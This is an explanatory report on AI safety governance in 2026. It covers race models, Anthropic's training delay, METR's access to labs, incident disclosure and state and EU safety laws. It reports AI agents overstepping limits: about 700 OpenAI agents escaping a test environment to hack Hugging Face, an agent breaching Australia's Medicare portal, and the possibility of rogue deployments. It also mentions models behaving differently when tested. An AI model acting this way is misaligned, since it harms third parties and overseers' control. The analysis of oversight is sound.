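- With an enmity of 0.5, 0.3 divided by 0.5 gives 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster.
- With an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe, because the other team would rather lose than win dangerously.

The size of the lead matters just as much. With full enmity and a lead of 0.9, the chance of disaster falls to 10%. So the danger is greatest when rivals are close together and strongly opposed to losing to one another. The frontier companies in 2026 seem much like this. More teams can also increase the danger.

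Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found, to their surprise, that information can also make the race more dangerous. Teams that know how close their rivals are may cut safety to stay ahead, while teams that don't know have less reason to cut it to any particular level. The information in their model is about skill, so the finding doesn't count against every kind of transparency. In the two-company game, an inspector who confirms that a rival has finished its safety tests can make it easier for both companies to stay careful. Such an inspector should probably reveal little about what the rival's AI can do.

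The model is simplified to one race with one winner, and it treats safety purely as a disadvantage. Real companies sell many products at once, and some safety work makes those products better.

### Penalties for companies that sign

In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts, Santos and colleagues (2022) looked for a remedy between empty pledges and rules that bind every developer. They modelled a population of developers that copy whichever strategies earn the most. In their model, careless developers progress faster than careful ones but risk a disaster that destroys their gains.

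The best policy depends on the risk of disaster. When a disaster is very likely, developers are careful in their own interest. When it is fairly likely, society would be better off if developers were careful, but carelessness still spreads because careless developers win races. When it is very unlikely, society gains more from speed. Penalizing all risky conduct helps in the middle case but slows useful work when the danger is small, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

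Their alternative is to let developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to be careful, and to punish only those who sign and then break it. In the model, this produced good results for society in all the short races they considered, whether other developers or an institution imposed the sanctions.

The two-company game shows why companies would sign a binding agreement. Suppose the agreement takes effect only if both sign, and a signatory that goes fast then loses an average of 3 points. If either company refuses, both go fast and earn 4 points each. If both sign, a company that goes fast alone earns 5 points instead of 8. That is less than the 6 points it earns when both are careful, so both stay careful. Each company therefore has a reason to sign voluntarily and then to keep the agreement, because breaking it carries a penalty.

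The safety pledges from Seoul and Paris are voluntary, like the agreement in the model, but they carry no penalty for a breach. An agreement like the one in the model would penalize breaches and prevent a company from lowering its standard alone. But if a third company refuses to sign and moves fast, the two signatories may both fall behind it and then want to leave too. Someone also has to find out who broke the agreement. The model is therefore encouraging for pledges only if companies accept real penalties and the most important rivals join.

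### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights better and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. No security incident had prompted the decision.

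Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had also delayed training that autumn, and that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

The delay is some evidence against the bleakest reading of the two-company game, because Anthropic chose to be careful when no law or shared agreement required it. How much the company gave up by delaying is less clear. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so serious that an employee would probably expose it, but even if that is true, the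 public would have to rely on a leak to find out.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that postponing Anthropic's training run until January would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of waiting. The group thinks its model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate is low mainly because Anthropic's staff can continue other research in the meantime, improving their methods and existing models so that the delayed run can start from a better position.

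Lifland expected more from a different step that Amodei announced the same day. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland predicted that if the company kept this up as AI took over more of its research, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not an independent check. A waiting period has a larger effect than the one-time training delay because it applies to every new generation of models.

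All of these forecasts depend on guesses about how quickly AI will speed up its own development. The estimate of 2 to 3 days also doesn't account for security improvements, which were part of the reason for the delay. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, the public could be safer even though dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

The estimate makes the delay look less harmful to Anthropic as well as less effective. If six weeks without pretraining sets the company's capabilities back by only a few days, the delay has hurt its competitive position less than "very substantial" suggests. Anthropic may still lose sales if its next product comes out six weeks late.

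In September, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had called earlier slowdowns a good first step. But he told Fortune (2026) that the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Anthropic's delay was ad hoc, since the company chose when to start it and can choose when to end it.

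## What outsiders are allowed to check

Anthropic's computing logs would show whether the company really delayed its training run in November 2026, but almost nobody outside the company can read them. How much outsiders can establish about an AI company depends on the access it gives them, which ranges from reading its published reports to working in its office.

*Transparency* means that outsiders can see what a company does, and *oversight* means that they can also correct it, for example by ordering another test or stopping a release. Most of the outside access that AI companies granted in 2026 provided transparency but gave outsiders no power over the company.

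### From reading reports to working inside

Readers of a company's published safety report can check whether its claims are consistent with each other and with how the model behaves in public, but they can't tell what the company left out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) concluded that in several respects AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than corporate accounts or the food supply.

Outside testers who try a model before release can prove that it is capable of something dangerous by getting it to do it. If they fail, they have shown only that they couldn't do so with the time and methods they had. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives the example of a model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions. It will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real attackers don't take their tasks from that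 set and may get much more out of the model. A test gives a lower bound on what the model can do. The bound is less reliable still if the model notices the test and behaves differently, a growing problem that IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes.

Tests before release also miss models that a company uses only internally. In early 2026, METR got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concludes that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier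 rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

Nobody could have reached those conclusions from published reports or by testing one company's new model. But METR depended on the companies for much of its information about internal use.

An investigator on the premises can follow a lead without waiting for the company to choose which documents to share. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI in August 2026, after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that they found roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face over six days, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two agents.

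Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six evaluators had company equipment and workspace. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) argued that these fell short of Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

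### A survey of sixteen employees

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what access to internal records can add. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of the relevant tests that they were no longer informative, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

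METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* sets out how the company got to "none":

1. Eleven people chose the lowest answer on offer, "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50%.
2. Five people answered something else. Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.
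3. Four of the five then gave the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

Anthropic had already published that five people first answered differently, so a careful reader could have found this out. The missing answer came out only because METR could ask questions. That error was small, and the wording of the lowest answer matters more. If all fifteen people who gave that answer had put the chance at 40%, the survey results would have been the same, even though 40% is not "very low". METR also thought that contacting only the people whose answers implied more risk could have biased the result.

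METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low, largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had run its own tests, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had the report's original evidence. The evidence from public use would not have been available to someone deciding whether to release the model.

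The review also had limits. METR received summaries of Anthropic's conversations with the five employees, so it was partly checking one Anthropic account against another. It did not review the report's sections on chemical and biological weapons, and it lacked the expertise to investigate in depth whether progress in automating AI research gives early warning of danger in those fields.

METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight".

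METR also had extensive private data for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Who approves what the public reads

Every company that let METR in kept some control over what it could publish.

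| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Study of four companies, May | Internal models and private information about their use | Which private evidence METR could publish |
| Review of Anthropic's February risk report, May | The report, a private supplement and answers to questions | Redactions and a veto on publication; Anthropic used neither |
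| Hugging Face investigation, August | What three investigators could examine at OpenAI in six days | Redactions; METR noted the important ones |
| Review of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, October | The internal report | Redactions and a veto on publication; Anthropic used neither |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic, November | A private report and extensive internal data | Redactions, which removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

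METR studied four companies and wrote a private report for each. The companies then approved which private evidence could be published but had no editorial control, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's posts.

The deepest access to Anthropic led to the heaviest redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted evidence, and say whether its findings depended on that evidence. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

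Redacting a way to speed up AI research is easier to justify than redacting something embarrassing, because publishing it could help every rival move faster. But the redactions also prevent readers from judging METR's reasoning for themselves. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were quite uncertain about it. When evidence is this ambiguous, one evaluator's summary, however honest, is a poor substitute for seeing it.

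Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, had explained why this matters six weeks earlier. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the science of controlling advanced AI is too young for evaluators to just certify that a company is safe. It said they should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions and judge which evaluators are good. Otherwise a company could choose a friendly evaluator without anyone noticing. Cotra thought the Hugging Face report came close to this standard, whereas readers of the November study have to take much more on trust.

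Donations fund METR, and companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they measure use of their models. METR is more independent than an ordinary corporate auditor because the companies it assesses don't pay it, but it still depends on them for future access. Its criticism of the February report suggests that this dependence hasn't made it timid. If METR ever does become timid, the field has few alternatives. The industry's own Frontier Model Forum (2025) acknowledged that few organisations could do rigorous and secure assessments, and that there were no technical standards for testing what frontier models can do.

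Giving more outsiders access also creates more places where secrets can leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but a company could reasonably ask about the incident before handing over its records.

### Testing by governments

The British and American governments have their own testing bodies. The UK's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the science and technology department, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce. Both began testing under voluntary agreements with companies, and no law entitled them to access models. In August 2024, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American body access to major new models before and after release.

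Under arrangements like these, a company can refuse to take part without breaking the law, though refusing might annoy a government that is also a customer. Testers who find something alarming can warn the company and brief ministers, but the company still decides whether to release. Apollo Research (2026), which runs its own evaluations, still described access before release as something several companies had granted voluntarily.

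Companies do sometimes act on the results. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the two institutes had found weaknesses in its products, which it then fixed. But if the testers found a problem that called for a six-month delay, they would have no legal power to require it.

Unlike nonprofits, government testers may have access to secret information about weapons, but their tests still go out of date. UK AISI calls an independent evaluation a "snapshot" of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and a company can change the system the week after the test.

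Testing can also cause incidents. On 4 August 2026 the British institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and that it was running without its usual cyber safeguards. The institute published its own account, so the public didn't have to wait for Anthropic to disclose the incident.

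### The Medicare breach

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, Fortune reported that month. That is very candid for a company with no general duty to publish them. But outsiders cannot tell what share of all incidents these cases represent, and a company that published none would look better.

One of OpenAI's incidents involved a government that had no idea anything had happened. An internal OpenAI agent, which had been researching medical spending, hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved data that wasn't public, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in the Australian parliament:

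| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security flaw | 88 |
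| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*).

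If the law had required OpenAI to report a breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the deadline would have fallen on 15 August at the latest, at least 26 days before the email. The agency could have closed the flaw that much sooner, before anyone else found it. But the rule would have shortened the 83-day delay by only about a third, because for most of that time OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done.

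A reporting deadline has to come with a duty to monitor agents and keep usable records. OpenAI found the breach by searching through billions of past agent runs. If the only duty were to report discoveries, a company could avoid reporting by not searching. Starting the deadline at the breach itself wouldn't solve this, since a company can't report something it hasn't noticed.

The report also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A law that named one office to receive such warnings, with staff on duty at all hours, could have saved most of that time.

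OpenAI had some reason to want to finish investigating first. Early accounts of the Hugging Face attack missed nearly all of the agents involved, and a hurried report can lead a government to focus on the wrong problem. The usual solution is to require a short warning first and a full report later.

### How Anthropic's disclosures compare

Anthropic did roughly this without a legal deadline. On 30 July 2026 it described three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which Anthropic published on 9 September, added a fourth incident and examined why the models behaved as they did. Anthropic wrote that it had notified everyone affected.

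The company's first search missed the fourth incident, which it found in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR. The prospect of outside review helped expose a breach before METR had read anything. This is decent evidence that giving outsiders access does some good even when they can't give orders.

Anthropic's record looks worse when measured from the breach instead of the discovery. The fourth incident dated from January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months, compared with less than two for the Medicare breach. A duty to report discoveries within 72 hours would not have shortened that delay. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million, Claude reviewed them, and the company found nothing else as serious. Using Claude is probably the only practical way to read so many transcripts, but one of Anthropic's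 models was therefore checking the conduct of others, and an outsider would want to test how much it misses.

Anthropic reported four incidents and OpenAI reported 19, but Anthropic counted break-ins to real outside systems, while OpenAI counted misbehaviour more broadly. The totals therefore don't show which company has the safer agents. A reporting duty with a common definition would make the counts easier to compare, though a company that searched harder for incidents would still report more.

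### Who can correct a company

In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR denied having claimed to audit anyone or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". METR has since gained much deeper access. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asked whether Anthropic's approach to evaluators would create meaningful oversight. So far the approach has mostly created transparency, much of it only for the evaluators.

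METR can persuade Anthropic to make changes. After objecting to the survey result, METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the missing answer, and published a second version of its review on that basis. Persuasion is less useful when a correction is expensive or urgent. METR's view that the mid-July models might have crossed an early warning threshold became public on 5 November, sixteen weeks later, and METR had no power to make Anthropic act on it.

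In May, METR reported in its study of four companies that agents given hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits to complete them. A month later, an OpenAI agent with a research task broke into the Medicare portal. METR had already published the general problem, but it couldn't require OpenAI to restrict its agents.

The Australian government could investigate, prosecute and propose new laws, and it set up a taskforce within weeks of learning about the breach. But it could not see into OpenAI's systems, so it had nothing to act on for nearly three months.

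## What the law requires and how breaches are punished

Three American states and the European Union have turned parts of the companies' safety pledges into legal duties, with fines for breaches. California's law has applied since January 2026, and the EU has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, but the most unusual duty in the Illinois law, a yearly independent audit, does not begin until 2028.

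| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations to train; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
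| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with the same revenue test for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general and a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Frontier developers, with the same revenue test for the audit | Publish a safety framework; pass it to an independent auditor every year | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
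| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

An operation is one step of arithmetic, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion of them. Legislators use the amount of calculation as a rough stand-in for how capable a model is.

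### Whether Washington has displaced the state laws

Congress could override the state laws but had not done so by mid-November 2026. A comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic was still pending then, according to *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

The president has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an executive order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard". An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or use a power Congress had already given them. The Federal Communications Commission opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws, and California opposed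 the inquiry. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* also mentions a letter in which 36 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to keep a clause overriding state AI laws out of the annual defence bill.

### How SB 53 turns a pledge into a duty

Before 2026, a company that ignored its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) changed this for large frontier developers, which it defines as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Affiliates' revenue counts, so a lab inside a big corporate group qualifies even if it earns little itself. The law works in four steps:

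1. *Write.* The company publishes a framework that describes its approach to ten topics, including its danger thresholds, the security of its model weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using models internally.
2. *Report.* When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of the risk assessments it made under the framework and the extent to which outsiders took part.
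3. *Comply.* If it departs from the framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, the attorney general can sue.
4. *Explain changes.* It can amend the framework, but has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The invented company's model scored 66 on the laboratory-planning test, above the threshold of 60, and its filter blocked 94% of dangerous requests instead of the promised 99%. If that promise is in the company's SB 53 framework, releasing the model anyway is now illegal.

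But if the managers first raised the threshold from 60 to 70 and published their reasons, the release would probably be legal. They might even release the model before the 30 days were up, although the accompanying report would probably reveal the change. For the same reason, SB 53 would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause promise in February 2026, eight weeks after the law took effect.

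The law therefore fixes the problem of companies promising a framework and never publishing one, as eight of the Seoul signatories did. It also makes it risky for a company to depart quietly from its framework or falsely claim to comply with it. But it leaves each company to decide how much danger is too much. The law sets no minimum standard for the ten topics, so a company could apparently satisfy the item on outside assessors by describing a very modest use of them.

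SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that promises six weeks of testing can be fined for stopping after four, so it is safer to promise only "appropriate" testing, which is so vague that the promise is very hard to break. An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

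A decent argument for this approach is that tests for dangerous models go out of date quickly and companies can revise a framework in weeks. But they can weaken it just as quickly, and no official has to approve the revision.

Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. Companies can redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years, which would help a later investigation. Still, the law doesn't give any official the power to order another test or stop a release.

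The law's coverage has two weaknesses. First, developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so some strong models may fall below the law's threshold of 10^26 operations. The state's technology department must recommend, by January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definition. Second, smaller frontier developers have duties, such as reporting critical incidents, but the clause that sets the fines names only the large ones.

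### Why the Hugging Face attack did not count

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI disclosed the attack, although Politico found that it fell outside the disclosure and enforcement provisions of California's SB 53 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The reason lies in how SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident". It covers:

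- theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it.

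Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Hugging Face attack, and $1 billion is a very high threshold for a hack. Below that amount, only the last item could cover an incident in which nobody got hurt, and a company can dispute whether its agents deceived it or how much the risk rose. OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal probably wouldn't have met the definition either. A shorter deadline wouldn't help with either incident, since the deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition.

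OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to extend it to models in training and testing. It wanted the law to cover conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face but not an attack by agents on their own developer's systems, which California says also happened at OpenAI.

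### New York's deadline and Illinois's auditors

New York started with a tougher law and then brought it closer to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul had objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity".

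The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law also left out the third-party audits of earlier drafts. But it kept a rule that companies must report incidents within 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California gives companies 15 days to report.

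New York's more important addition may be a regulator. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the Department of Financial Services with the power to make rules. The office could, for example, specify what a framework must contain without waiting for a new law. Large developers will help fund it. According to Davis Polk, the office will enforce some provisions and the attorney general will enforce others. The office's value will depend on its staff and on how far it uses its power to make rules.

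Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. The law requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Latham & Watkins, the audit rule applies above the same $500 million revenue threshold, and only the state attorney general can enforce the law.

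DLA Piper (2026) reports that the auditor must be independent and suitably experienced, and must have access to all the materials it needs. The auditor must also follow the company's security and confidentiality rules. If two companies have the same framework but one tests for six weeks and the other for four days, an auditor who can read the testing records should be able to see the difference.

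The weakness of the audits is the standard they apply. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that they confirm whether companies comply "with their own standards". If a company sets its threshold at 85 problems instead of 60, the auditor can verify that the model scored below 85. But the law sets no official threshold to compare that with, so a company could pass every audit by promising little and doing what it promised.

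The company also chooses the auditor, and few organisations can do this work yet. Some auditors may be reluctant to write a harsh report about a client that could hire someone else next year. Accountants who audit listed companies face the same temptation to be lenient, and independence rules only reduce it.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national standard, because the largest developers will operate in all of them. That seems right for companies that sell widely in the United States, but a developer in China that only posts its model weights online would be much harder to hold to that standard.

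### Why the EU's duties are harder to rewrite

The EU's AI Act sets companies' duties itself instead of leaving them to each company's framework. Every provider of a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of such models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

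If the invented company raised its threshold from 60 problems to 70, it would still have to reduce the risk. The European Commission could ask for the test results, demand access to the model and run its own evaluation. It could also ask the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market, and fine the company if it refused. California's attorney general has no comparable power under SB 53.

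The Act's duties are broad, so most companies rely on a Code of Practice to work out what they mean. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but following it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply and show this by other means.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Refusing has different consequences here than it had in Seoul or Paris, because Meta still has the same duties and faces the same fines as the companies that signed.

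The safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. They have to decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept and explain why. So European companies and their American rivals still set many of their own thresholds. The Commission can challenge a weak threshold, but it would need enough technical knowledge to win an argument with the model's developers.

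The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

### What a fine costs a large company

A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $19,000 a minute, so about 53 minutes of revenue would cover the largest fine for a single SB 53 violation.

| Penalty | Maximum | Time to take in that much revenue |
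|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 53 minutes |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 2 hours 38 minutes |
| EU AI Act, 3% of turnover | $300 million | 11 days |

Revenue isn't profit, so the fines would hurt more than these times suggest, especially at a company that loses money. But launching sooner can also bring in a lot of money. The same company takes in about $27 million a day. If skipping a test lets it launch a new model one day sooner, and the model raises that day's revenue by 4%, the company gains about $1.1 million, enough to cover the fine.

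The expected cost is lower still because a breach may go undetected. If the chance of detection is 10%, the $1 million fine costs $100,000 on average, or five minutes of revenue. The EU's maximum fine costs $30 million on average, or a little more than a day of revenue.

These fines are for a single violation, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations. Suppose a company releases three models and fails to publish required assessments in four categories for each. The limit is $3 million if a court counts one violation per model, and $12 million, or about ten and a half hours of revenue, if it counts every missing assessment. The fine also depends on severity, so the attorney general may not get the maximum. A lawsuit can cost the company much more than the fine if it exposes internal emails or frightens customers.

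### Accusations against OpenAI under SB 53

The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul pledges, has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with several releases, but only the attorney general can sue for the fines.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

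OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In its view, the safeguards were necessary only for a model that also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work independently for long periods). Its tests hadn't found this in GPT-5.3-Codex. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report published with the model. The general counsel of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, didn't find either document ambiguous.

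OpenAI may be right about its intention, but it clarified its legal duty in the same report in which it explained why that duty didn't apply. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks independently. If a court interprets ambiguous promises in the company's favor, companies will have even more reason to make vague promises.

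The later accusation is easier to check. In May 2026 OpenAI published a new Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal duties. In it, the company promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of the four categories that the EU's code singles out. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI then published no tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

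OpenAI again said that it was confident in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the new document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". That answer is weaker because the older framework does not cover the same ground. It has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face attack had made most prominent.

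This dispute shows a benefit of turning pledges into law, because a watchdog found the gap by comparing two public documents. It also shows that outsiders can be unsure which promises bind a company when it has several frameworks. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute would be about whether it had to publish them.

The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it was committed to enforcing California's laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation. When it sued OpenAI in November, it relied on much older laws.

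### When a false safety promise is deception

Consumer law can also make a safety pledge enforceable. If a company tells customers that it monitors every test around the clock, and it doesn't, it may have deceived them even if no AI statute required the monitoring. Consumer law can cover pledges outside an SB 53 framework and companies below the $500 million threshold.

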